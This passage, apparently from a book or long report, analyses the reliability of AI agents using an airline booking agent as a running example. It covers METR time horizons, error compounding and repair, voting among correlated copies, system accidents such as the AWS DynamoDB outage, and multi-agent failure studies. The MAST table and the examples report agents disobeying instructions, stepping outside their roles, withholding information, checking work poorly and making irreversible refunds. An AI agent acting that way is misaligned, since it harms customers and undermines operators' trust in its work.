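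With a shape parameter of 0.37, the human value, a person with a ten-hour horizon would fail more than one in a hundred tasks lasting half a second, but no tasks are that short.

The measured hazard rate could also fall even if an agent does not become more dependable as it works. METR's data record whether agents completed tasks of different lengths, and the hazard rate comes from comparing those tasks. If half of all tasks carry a 10% chance of failure in each hour and the other half 50%, the agent fails on 30% of them in the first hour. The remaining tasks are mostly the easier kind, so the failure rate drops to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, although no individual task has become safer. Ord raised this possibility in 2025. It fits METR's finding that on tasks of about 90 minutes to three hours, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third,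 and had mixed results on the rest.

### METR's recent measurements

In March, METR (2026) estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, then the leader on this measure, at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at only a little over an hour. The drop was steeper than either a constant hazard or a Weibull curve with shape 0.6 would predict. Under those models, the 80% horizon would have been almost four hours and about one hour and fifty minutes, respectively. The estimates are very rough, however. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for the 50% horizon. Cotra, who works at METR, explains that the suite had few very long tasks and that METR had often estimated how long those tasks take humans instead of measuring it.

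Newer models then became too capable for the suite to measure reliably. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper limit on the model's abilities, though it still occasionally misread nuanced instructions.

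*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful. A long time horizon on software tasks that a computer can check is therefore weak evidence about how well a booking agent will decide whether a customer's hardship deserves an exception.

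### Why nobody knows the 99% horizon

METR does not report 99% horizons. Measuring them would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. An agent with a true success rate of 99% has a 37% chance of passing 100 independent tasks without a failure, so a perfect score would not show that an agent's true rate is above 99%. One wrong answer key among the 100 tasks could make a perfect agent appear to have a 99% success rate.

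Researchers therefore have to extend a curve beyond the range where the data can check it. METR uses a log-logistic curve,

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}},$$

where $\beta$ sets how steeply success declines. By Ord's account, Hamilton found that this fitted slightly better than the Weibull. Yet the Weibull gave a 99% horizon only a twentieth as long. METR compared the curves in March by predicting results on groups of tasks that it had left out of the fitting, and the two did about equally well. Ord slightly prefers the Weibull because it seemed more plausible before anyone looked at the data, but calls the 99% horizons "deeply uncertain".

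Failures on very easy tasks can also distort the fitted curve. When METR changed Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because the curve was steeper without those failures. Its 80% horizon almost doubled.

The human times are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error as large as the differences between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3 but barely change the doubling time.

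Even if the time a task takes a human is measured perfectly, the task may not be as hard for an agent as its length suggests. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that difficulty barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. The nine-minute horizon in the example falls within that range, so an airline that allowed its agent to do nine-minute jobs but not twenty-minute ones would be separating jobs that, on these data, differ little in difficulty.

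It is easier to estimate how fast horizons at high success rates are growing than how long they are. The 50% and 80% horizons have followed similar trends, so METR expects horizons at higher success rates to do the same. The web version of *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025) explains that if developers cut the hazard by the same factor throughout a task, every horizon grows by that factor, whatever the shape of the curve. So 99% horizons may well be doubling every few months, though nobody has measured how long they are.

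### When agents repair their mistakes

An obvious objection to all this compounding is that agents notice mistakes and fix them. If the booking agent selects the wrong date, it may see the error on the confirmation page and go back. Let $r$ be the chance that it repairs an error before the error does harm. A step now goes wrong for good only if the agent makes a mistake and fails to repair it, so the chance of finishing becomes

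$$\left[1-(1-p)(1-r)\right]^n.$$

An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps and repairs none of its errors has an even chance of completing a 69-step task. If it repairs half its errors, it has the same chance at 138 steps, and if it repairs nine in ten, at 693. Good error correction can therefore help as much as a tenfold cut in the underlying model's error rate.

This assumes that checking does no damage, but an agent can also change a correct step into a wrong one. Suppose it repairs nine in ten real errors but spoils one correct step in 200. The task length at which it has even odds of success falls from 693 steps to about 116. If it spoils one in 110, the checking gains nothing. Even a small rate of false alarms matters because correct steps outnumber wrong ones by 99 to 1.

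There is little direct evidence on how often agents repair their errors in real work. Ord initially argued that they were bad at it, but that argument relied on a constant hazard rate, which he has since abandoned. The lower shape parameter for people might mean that they recover better, but a mixture of strong and weak performers could also produce it. Sinha and colleagues did not count a corrected total as a success, and they found that merely telling models to check their answers did not fully stop earlier errors from causing new ones. They consider self-correction promising where mistakes are acceptable and easy to undo.

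In many of METR's software tasks, an agent can run its code, see it crash and try again, and METR scores the solution it finally submits. The measured time horizons therefore include a good deal of recovery from errors. An equally skilled booking agent might do worse, because some of its actions take effect immediately and it gets no second attempt at them.

An agent can safely repeat a search for flights. But if it releases the last four seats on an otherwise full flight, another customer may take them within seconds, and the agent can't undo that, just as it can't undo a passport leak.

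Suppose one error in ten is irreversible. With 99% success per step, an agent that repairs nine-tenths of its other errors reaches even odds of failure at about 364 steps, compared with 693 if all its errors were reversible. Repairing every reversible error would only bring it back to 693. To go further, the agent would have to make fewer irreversible errors, or the airline would have to delay irreversible actions long enough for someone to cancel them.

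## Why backup copies often fail together

Because some mistakes can't be undone, the airline might want to check the booking agent's actions before they are carried out. It could run three copies of the agent on every request, have each propose the next action, and carry out only an action that at least two of them propose. The copies must not act on their own, because each might pay the same refund. This is a form of *redundancy*, which means having more than one component that can do the same job, so that one can fail without loss.

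### Two votes out of three

Let $p$ now be the chance that a copy gets a step wrong, and suppose that the copies fail independently. The vote goes wrong if exactly two copies fail, which can happen in three ways, or if all three do. The chance of this is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 = 3p^2 - 2p^3 \approx 3p^2.$$

If each copy gets 1% of steps wrong, the vote gets about 0.03% wrong, or one step in 3,400. The stranded family's thirty steps would then all go right 99% of the time instead of 74%, but would take three times as much computation. Voting helps less when the copies are less reliable. If each copy is wrong 30% of the time, the vote is wrong 22% of the time, and if each is wrong more than half the time, voting increases the error rate.

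The formula counts any two wrong copies as a failure. But they might propose different wrong actions, leaving no majority, and the airline can then pass the case to an employee. Some systems use redundancy only to detect such disagreements, which takes just two programs. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) gives two examples. On the Airbus A310, two programs controlled the slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they kept disagreeing, since the crew had backup procedures for landing without it. On Swedish railways around Gothenburg, a disagreement turned the signals red.

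### What independence is worth

Butler and Finelli calculated how much depends on the assumption that copies fail independently. They imagined three versions of a life-critical program that run once a second and vote, each with a one-in-a-million chance of failing on any run. If the versions fail independently, the vote fails about three times in a trillion runs. Over the 3,600 runs in an hour, that comes to

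$$3 \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-6} \times 3{,}600 \approx 1.08 \times 10^{-8},$$

or about one failure in a hundred million hours, which is well inside their ultrareliable range. Without independence, they put the hourly chance of failure anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. The upper figure is too high for a vote, because it counts hours in which only one version fails. But three versions that always failed together would fail about once in 280 hours, exactly as often as one version alone.

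Engineers can reasonably assume that hardware components wear out independently. They can put redundant computers in separate boxes with separate power supplies and shield them from each other. Even then, several components can fail together for a shared reason, which is called a *common-cause failure*. Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed because one mode of vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

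Ordinary software is much worse in this respect because three identical copies of a program contain the same faults. The same input usually makes all three give the same wrong answer, so a vote among them doesn't catch the error.

It takes only a small share of common causes to spoil a vote. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) models three voting language-model agents by assuming that some fraction of their failures comes from a cause that defeats all three, while the rest occur independently. For three agents that each fail 1% of the time, the model gives these results:

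| Share of failures with a common cause | Chance that the vote fails | Improvement over one agent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.03% | 34 times |
| 10% | 0.12% | 8 times |
| 50% | 0.51% | 2 times |
| 90% | 0.90% | 1.1 times |

In the 10% row, more agents could never bring the improvement above tenfold, because every extra agent would fail along with the others.

The program that counts the votes can also fail. If it picks the wrong answer once in 1,000 steps, the whole system errs at least that often, however many agents vote. Voting also would not prevent the booking agent's double refund, because the coordinating program would retry the payment however many agents had approved it. *More Agents, More Reliable?* suggests sending disagreements to a human reviewer instead of the vote-counter, but the reviewer can make mistakes too.

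### Twenty-seven versions of one program

To avoid copying faults, engineers in the 1970s and 1980s proposed *N-version programming*, in which separate teams each write a version of a program from the same specification. The versions run side by side, and the system chooses an output by vote. Supporters hoped that programs written independently would also fail independently.

Knight and Leveson tested this with 27 students at two American universities. Each student wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. To qualify, a program had to pass 200 random tests, and each program got a different set so that a shared one would not filter out common faults. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the answers with those of a 28th version they had good reason to trust.

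Six of the programs never failed, and the average version failed on about seven inputs in 10,000. If the failures had been independent, two or more versions would have failed together on about 126 of the million inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight versions failed at once. The number of shared failures was 100 standard deviations above the prediction, far more than Knight and Leveson needed to reject independence at the 99% confidence level.

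Many of the shared mistakes were in geometry. One task was to decide whether three points lie on a straight line. Seen from one of the points, the other two may lie in the same direction or in opposite directions, and more than one student forgot the second case. This mistake made one program fail on 231 inputs and another on 37, all of which were among the 231. Every common fault in the preliminary analysis appeared at both universities, so the students had not copied from their neighbours.

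With voting, the average group of three versions failed on about four inputs in 100,000, roughly a seventeenth of the rate for a single version. If the versions had failed independently, voting would have reduced the rate more than six hundredfold.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avižienis, later the first author of the 2004 definitions of faults and failures, was the leading supporter of N-version programming. He and his former students objected that the experiment had tested a casual classroom exercise. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a stricter process, with requirements for diversity and rules that isolate the teams from each other. His group at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) had also run an experiment with six programs in six languages, and found only one identical pair among the 82 faults they removed before accepting the programs.

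In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults was a mistake, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no sign in the published papers that the UCLA group had tested whether failures were independent. They also argued that the UCLA specification prescribed so much of the design, including the algorithms, that the six programs had little room to differ.

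The two sides also disagreed about what counts as a failure. One critic argued that a voting system fails only when a majority gives the same wrong answer. Knight and Leveson replied that by this standard, a program that always aborts would be perfectly reliable. They were right about flight control, where the computer has to keep working. A booking agent can stop and ask for help, so the critic's definition suits it better, as long as the airline also counts how often the agent stops.

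The complaint about students was fair, but it also applied to the UCLA experiment. More important evidence came from a NASA group led by David Eckhardt, which used 20 programs written by a method close to UCLA's. Knight and Leveson report that the group, which included one of their critics, also rejected the assumption that the programs fail independently. The group's paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, points out that redundant hardware works because its parts wear out independently, whereas software doesn't wear out.

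By 2001 the argument had mostly shifted to how much N-version programming helps. In *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) called the assumption that versions fail independently untenable, but saw clear evidence of some gain in reliability. Researchers did not agree on how large the gain was, and it remained hard to measure for a particular system.

### Inputs that are hard for everyone

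Programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate and no one influences both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Multiversion Software*, explained this with a function that they called the intensity of coincident errors. Write $\theta(x)$ for the chance that a version by a randomly chosen team fails on input $x$. Two separately written versions both fail on that input with chance $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

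$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

The first term on the right is the probability that the versions fail together if their failures are independent. The second is the variance of $\theta$, which measures how much inputs differ in difficulty. This variance is positive unless every input is equally hard, so the versions will usually fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent.

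The same reasoning applies to repeated runs of one language model, where $\theta(x)$ is the chance that a single run fails on request $x$. The two booking agents described earlier each completed 90% of requests. A majority vote among three runs would cut failures from 10% to 2.8% for the agent that failed at random, but it would not help the agent that failed on every multi-city trip.

Most real systems are somewhere in between. Suppose that one request in twenty is hard, and that each copy fails on a fifth of the hard requests and on none of the others. Each copy then fails on 1% of all requests. The vote fails on 0.52% of them, about seventeen times the rate that $3p^2$ predicts, even though the copies fail independently on any single request.

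### Language models that make the same mistakes

Agents often share training data, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, so language models are likely to find the same requests hard. The problem should be worst when the agents all use the same model. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested this on 18,000 tasks in which one agent handed its work to another. Ordinary code scored the results, so they did not depend on a language model's judgement.

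When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the tasks where either failed. They failed together on about 36% of all tasks, compared with about 15% if their failures had been independent. Some of the second agent's failures may have come from bad work handed over by the first. But the association was significantly weaker when the researchers gave the second agent a different model, so sharing a model must account for part of it. Once the models differed, choosing them from different companies made no further significant difference.

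Many developers have one agent check another's work, often using the same model for both. Pan and colleagues warn against multiplying the reliabilities of such agents. If the booking agent misses 1% of improper refunds and its checker also misses 1%, the airline might expect one in 10,000 to get through. If nine-tenths of the misses are shared, as in the Mistral test, nearly one in 100 gets through. The airline can find this out only by running both agents on the same requests and counting how often they both fail.

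Using different models helps, but only a little. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models write programs for 224 contest-style problems in five programming languages. They threw out programs that failed three basic tests, then simulated votes among the rest. Single programs solved a problem completely 88% of the time, groups of three 90% and groups of five 91%.

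| Programs in the vote | Share of the possible gain achieved, different models | Share achieved, same model |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The "possible gain" is the improvement voting would have brought if failures had been independent. Asking a model to reason step by step, or to be unconventional, barely changed which tests its programs failed. The programs were also more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input, where a backup would be most useful.

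Including weaker models can outweigh the benefit of diversity. Groups of five programs from a single model solved 94% of problems, compared with 91% for mixed groups, even though voting captured less of the single-model groups' possible gain. This is probably because more of the strong models' programs passed the basic tests, so those models supplied more of the single-model groups. An airline with one excellent model and two poor ones might do better to run the excellent model three times. Most of the twelve models were small or already old by 2026, but the stronger ones tended to fail on different inputs from the others. The least correlated pair, GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash, had about a third of the excess overlap of the most correlated pair.

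Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the missile-interceptor experiment with AI agents in place of the students. They tried 69 combinations of coding tool, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 qualifying tests. Of these, 27 made no errors on a million inputs. Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently.

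Many of the programs again made the same mistake in geometry. Two of the conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. These programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. The mistake appeared in programs written in different languages and by different companies' tools. Of the 146 pairs of programs in different languages in which both had failed at least once, 81 pairs failed on exactly the same inputs.

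Ron and colleagues still consider the method useful, because voting cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that gain came from outvoting a single bad program, which failed on 10,469 inputs and accounted for more than half of all failures. No group of three failed on more than 419. Voting protects well against one unusually poor version, but it can't remove a mistake that two of the three share. The threefold improvement is much smaller than the seventeenfold improvement from the students' programs in 1986, though 27 of the newer programs were flawless, which left less to improve.

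### The San Francisco power cut

Copies can also fail together without making a mistake, if they all need the same help at the same time. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco, and many of Waymo's driverless cars stopped in the streets. Waymo said its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from remote staff that it is safe to proceed. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but they sent so many requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution early in its operations. It said it would adapt them to the size of its fleet and give the cars more information about power cuts.

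Asking a person is a sensible backup for a single car, but the whole fleet shared one team, and the power cut sent that team requests from all over the city. The airline faces the same risk if it sends every split vote to its staff. They might handle twenty cases on a normal day, then receive several hundred on the first morning of a strike.

### A million moves without an error

Voting can also work very well. In the Towers of Hanoi puzzle, the player moves discs of different sizes between three pegs, one at a time, without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. With 20 discs, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) used voting to get GPT-4.1 mini, a small language model, to make every move correctly. By the compounding formula, a model that errs once in 1,000 moves would have practically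 no chance of doing this without voting.

Their system, MAKER, first breaks the task into single moves. Each call gives the model the general strategy, the current position of the discs and the previous move, and the model returns the next move and the new position. Because no call includes the long record of earlier moves, mistakes in that record can't make new ones more likely, whereas earlier mistakes did have that effect in the addition tests of Sinha and colleagues.

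MAKER then holds a vote on every move. It keeps asking the model until one answer is ahead of every other by $k$ votes. To see how well this works, let $p$ again be the chance of a correct answer, and make the pessimistic assumption that all wrong answers are the same. Every sequence of votes that ends with the right answer $k$ ahead has a mirror image that ends with the wrong answer $k$ ahead. The first sequence contains $k$ more right votes and $k$ fewer wrong ones, so it is $(p/(1-p))^k$ times as likely as the second. The chance of getting all $s$ moves right is therefore

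$$\left[1+\left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k\right]^{-s}.$$

With $p = 0.99$, the fraction in the brackets is 1/99. For $k = 3$, the chance of an error on each move is the cube of that fraction, about one in 970,000, so a solution of 1,048,575 moves contains 1.08 errors on average. For $k = 4$, the chance falls to about one in 96 million.

| Lead required ($k$) | Average errors in the whole task | Chance of no errors | Average calls per move |
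|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no vote) | 10,486 | practically zero | 1 |
| 2 | 107 | practically zero | 2.04 |
| 3 | 1.08 | 34% | 3.06 |
| 4 | 0.011 | 98.9% | 4.08 |

Raising $k$ from 3 to 4 increases the cost by a third and makes success nearly certain rather than unlikely. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so much longer tasks need only slightly larger votes. In the actual run, $k = 3$ was enough because the model's error rate was closer to one in 1,000 than one in 100.

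All this assumes that the model's errors on a given move are independent from one call to the next. Meyerson and colleagues checked this beforehand by running the model twice on 10,000 randomly chosen moves, and it never got the same move wrong both times. That rules out strong correlation, but a single unusually hard move can make a million-move task fail, and a sample of 10,000 would probably miss it.

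The third part of MAKER reduces this danger by discarding suspect answers before the vote. It rejects any answer that is too long or in the wrong format, since either can be a sign that the model has become confused. Answers longer than about 700 tokens, the short pieces of text that models produce, were wrong roughly one time in ten. When the researchers kept long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, far more moves had two wrong answers in the first two votes than would be expected if errors were independent. Discarding both kinds removed some of these shared errors, but one move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

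Like the Mistral test, MAKER used a single model, but it got the opposite result. The equation for hard inputs suggests why. The Mistral agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, so they probably failed some tasks every time. Almost every Hanoi move was easy for GPT-4.1 mini, and its errors were mostly random, the kind that voting is good at removing.

The method requires the steps to be known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues gave the model a complete strategy for the puzzle, so it did not have to plan. They report promising early results on multiplying large numbers with agents that also vote on how to divide up a problem, but they leave open whether every important task can be divided this way. The booking agent could use voting to decide a ticket's fare class. Whether a customer's bereavement justifies an exception seems harder to break down, and two sensible answers might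 not match word for word.

Voting also works only if the correct answer is the most likely one at every step. Suppose that on one kind of request the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time and the right one 40%. With $k = 3$ the right answer wins the vote only 23% of the time, and with $k = 4$ only 16%, so a larger vote makes the system more likely to be wrong. The booking agent's missing voucher rule could easily lead most copies to propose the same excessive cash refund, which the vote would then approve. The refund tool's own check would still stop the payment, because it doesn't depend on how the agents read their instructions.

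## Failures between parts that each work

Voting and checking guard against mistakes by individual parts, but they help much less when every part does its own job correctly and the harm comes from how the parts interact. Leveson (2004) argues in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk* that standard methods of risk analysis handle such accidents badly.

### Leveson's accident model

The standard methods treat an accident as a chain of events that begins when something breaks. An engineer lists the parts, estimates how likely each is to fail, and improves the worst ones. This works for a burst pipe, but it does little to prevent what Perrow called system accidents, in which the parts interact in a way that nobody controlled. Making the parts more reliable would not change how they interact.

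Leveson's alternative is STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst writes down constraints that the system must never violate. *System safety engineering* (2014) gives an example from the pesticide plant at Bhopal in India, where the chemical MIC must never come into contact with water. The analyst then asks which people, programs and devices are supposed to enforce each constraint, and what information they act on. An accident happens when together they fail to enforce a constraint. This can happen without anything breaking, for example if one of them has outdated information or two of them give conflicting commands.

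NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander in December 1999, probably because its descent engines shut down too early. A magnetic sensor in each of its three legs was meant to detect touchdown and trigger the shutdown. The jolt of the legs unfolding during the descent probably produced a false touchdown signal, and the software acted on it. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Panel Faults NASA's Mars Missions*, the engines probably stopped about 130 feet up, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 50 miles per hour. SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee* describes the review board's evidence for this explanation as compelling, but no flight data confirm it.

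The legs unfolded, the sensors responded to movement, and the software stopped the engines when it had a touchdown signal. Route Fifty's *Line of missing code doomed Mars spacecraft* (2000) blames the software, and Avižienis and colleagues count a missing requirement as a fault. Whether a component "failed" therefore depends partly on whether the word covers a program that does what its programmers intended but not what the mission needed. Under either definition, engineers could have tested the sensors and the shutdown routine separately and found nothing wrong with either.

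### Amazon's outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, a failure at Amazon's data centres in northern Virginia began to take down other companies' services. Heise's *AWS Outage* reports that it crippled the messaging app Signal for hours, along with Amazon's own video and music streaming. The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, traces the failure to two copies of the same program.

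DynamoDB is a database that many other Amazon services depend on. To reach it, a program looks up its address in DNS, the internet's address book. Amazon constantly adds and removes machines, so it updates these addresses automatically. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new list of addresses, called a plan. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, put the plans into effect. They run independently in separate zones, so updates continue if one zone fails.

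Before an Enactor applies a plan, it checks once that the plan is newer than the one in force. When it finishes, it deletes plans that are much older than its own. Both rules are sensible, but that night they combined badly:

1. One Enactor made its check, began applying a plan, and ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner kept producing newer plans, and another Enactor quickly applied the latest.
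3. The fast Enactor started deleting old plans.
4. At the same moment the slow Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional address. Relying on its earlier check, it overwrote the new plan with its old one.
5. The fast Enactor deleted that old plan, which was now the one in use, and every address for DynamoDB in the region disappeared.

The deletion also prevented every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair the system by hand.

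Engineers call this a race condition because the result depends on which process acts first. AWS describes it as a "latent defect", so here too the software was flawed. But the slow Enactor's check was correct at the time, and the fast Enactor was right to delete a plan many generations old. In Leveson's terms, nothing enforced the constraint that the system must never delete the plan in use. Redundancy was supposed to keep the service running, but it also made the race possible, because the race could only happen with more than one Enactor.

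Engineers found the source of the problem in 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., just over two and a half hours into the outage. The outage lasted another twelve hours because the failure had already spread.

The DynamoDB outage spread first to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. An EC2 management program holds a lease on each physical machine and confirms it every few minutes using DynamoDB. While the database was unreachable, servers that were already running carried on, but the leases gradually expired, and a machine without a lease could not host new servers. When the database came back, the program tried to renew all the expired leases, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added more work to the queue. The engineers had no established procedure for this. At 4:14 a.m., after trying several other fixes, they limited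 incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the program. By 5:28 it had renewed every lease.

Next, a backlog built up in the program that connects new servers to the network, so customers could start servers that then couldn't communicate. Amazon's load balancers, which spread traffic across many machines, have a separate system that checks which machines are healthy. Some checks failed only because the network settings had not arrived, so the system took healthy machines out of service, returned them when the next check passed, and removed them again. The extra work slowed the checks and set off an automatic safeguard that withdrew capacity from whole zones. At 9:36 a.m. engineers switched the safeguard off, which brought the healthy machines back.

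Amazon's customer support site also failed that night, on a smaller scale. It moved to another region, as its designers intended. They had also designed it to bypass the account data system if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid data, and the site locked out legitimate customers.

AWS disabled the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the race. It also promised to limit how much capacity the health checks can remove at once and to test how the lease program recovers. These limits and tests may matter more than fixing the race, because any other long database failure could have started the same sequence.

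### What goes wrong in teams of agents

Amazon's race condition could also occur at the airline, between two booking agents. During the strike, one agent checks that a stranded family has no newer booking, then waits for a reply from a slow partner airline. Meanwhile, a second agent finds the family better seats and begins clearing out old bookings. When the reply arrives, the first agent replaces the new itinerary with the old one. The second agent then deletes the old itinerary as out of date, leaving the family with no seats. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) concludes more generally that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

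*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known attempt to classify the failures of teams of LLM agents. Six experts read 150 traces, which are full records of agents working on a task, and noted what went wrong without using a prepared list. They grouped their notes into categories and refined the definitions until three annotators, working separately, largely agreed. The annotators' Cohen's kappa was 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A language model, whose kappa with the experts was 0.77, then labelled over 1,600 traces from seven multi-agent systems.

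The result is the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, or MAST, which has 14 kinds of failure in three groups:

| Group | Kind of failure | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeats steps | 15.7% |
| | Doesn't know when to stop | 12.4% |
| | Disobeys the task instructions | 11.8% |
| | Loses the conversation history | 2.8% |
| | Steps outside its role | 1.5% |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acts against its own reasoning | 13.2% |
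| | Drifts away from the task | 7.4% |
| | Doesn't ask when something is unclear | 6.8% |
| | Restarts the conversation | 2.2% |
| | Ignores another agent's input | 1.9% |
| | Withholds information | 0.8% |
| Verification (24%) | Checks the work incorrectly | 9.1% |
| | Checks little or nothing | 8.2% |
| | Stops too early | 6.2% |

The table in MAST is weaker evidence of bad coordination between agents than its group names suggest, though people often cite MAST to show that agents fail for this reason. A single agent can repeat steps or act against its own reasoning. The two kinds of failure that plainly need a second agent, ignoring its input and withholding information from it, make up less than 3% of the total.

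The labels are also uncertain. *MAESTRO* (2026) compared several AI judges and found that they sometimes disagreed about the detailed cause of a failure, even when they had the same final output and the correct answer. It also found that failed runs often finish without an error message, which makes the cause harder to find.

Common failures are not necessarily important ones. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied the MAST categories to newer models and compared failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect checking best distinguished the two, appearing with Gemini 3 Flash in 66% of failed runs and 14% of successful ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in debates between agents, mostly small open models. Of 500 debates that reached the right answer, 91% contained at least one error. Reasoning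 errors were equally common in successful and failed debates, but agents stuck to a wrong framing of the question in 60% of the failures and 8% of the successes. Increasing the team from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting the agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 75% to 36%.

Cemri and colleagues also tried to fix two of the systems they studied. One was ChatDev, in which agents play the staff of a software company. It originally completed 25% of a set of 32 programming tasks. It completed 34% when the researchers rewrote the roles so that the chief executive had the final say, and 41% when they instead sent work back for revision until a reviewing agent approved it. The language model stayed the same, so the improvement came from how the team was organised. But the larger gain was only five tasks, and ChatDev still failed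 most of the 32 tasks. In the second system, which solved mathematics problems, better instructions raised accuracy from about 85% to 90%.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models alone won't be enough, because a badly organised group can fail even when its members are capable. However, they used models from the generation of GPT-4o and Claude 3.7, and a better model might well avoid some of the most common failures in the table, such as disobeying instructions.

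### When a team beats a single agent

MAST does not compare teams of agents with agents working alone. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) does. It tested 260 configurations, combining nine language models, six benchmarks and five ways of organising the work. One of the five used a single agent, and the other four used teams. In an *independent* team, agents worked separately and a program joined their outputs without comparing them. In a *centralised* team, one agent assigned the work and checked the results. In a *decentralised* team, agents debated with each other. A *hybrid* team had both a coordinator and direct messages between members. All had the same tools and the same total computing budget.

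| Benchmark | Success of a single agent | Change with the best team | Change with the worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web browsing | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Workplace tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | 52% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70.0% |

The changes are relative to the single agent, so the 80.8% gain means success rose from 35% to 63%. Overall, teams averaged 0.3% worse than one agent.

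The extremes may reflect how easily each task can be divided. In financial analysis, one agent can read company filings while another reads the news, and a coordinator can combine what they find. Making an object in Minecraft takes a few steps in a fixed order. A single agent looked up the recipe, placed the materials and finished. The centralised team assigned the recipe to one agent and the inventory to another, though both were instantly available, and used up its budget on messages. Each team had the same total budget as a single agent, so these results show how well teams used a fixed budget, and a team with a larger one might lose less.

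Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These widely repeated figures estimate, from the text of the traces, how much extra work coordination failures cause, not how much more often the teams failed. Independent teams failed on 63% of tasks, about 1.2 times the 53% rate for single agents, and centralised teams failed almost exactly as often as single agents. In the statistical model that Kim and colleagues built to predict success, error amplification had no significant effect once they accounted for the other measures of coordination.

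That model explains a modest 37% or so of the variation among configurations outside the data it was fitted to. The measures of coordination contribute little of this, since a simpler model with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents explains 36%. The full model is better at choosing between designs, and picked the best one for 87% of the configurations held back for testing, compared with 20% expected from random choice.

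Its best-supported finding is that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45% of the time. The booking agent succeeds 99% of the time, which gives the airline a reason not to split routine refunds among several agents. The finding is weaker evidence about whether a second agent should check those refunds.

### What gets lost in a handoff

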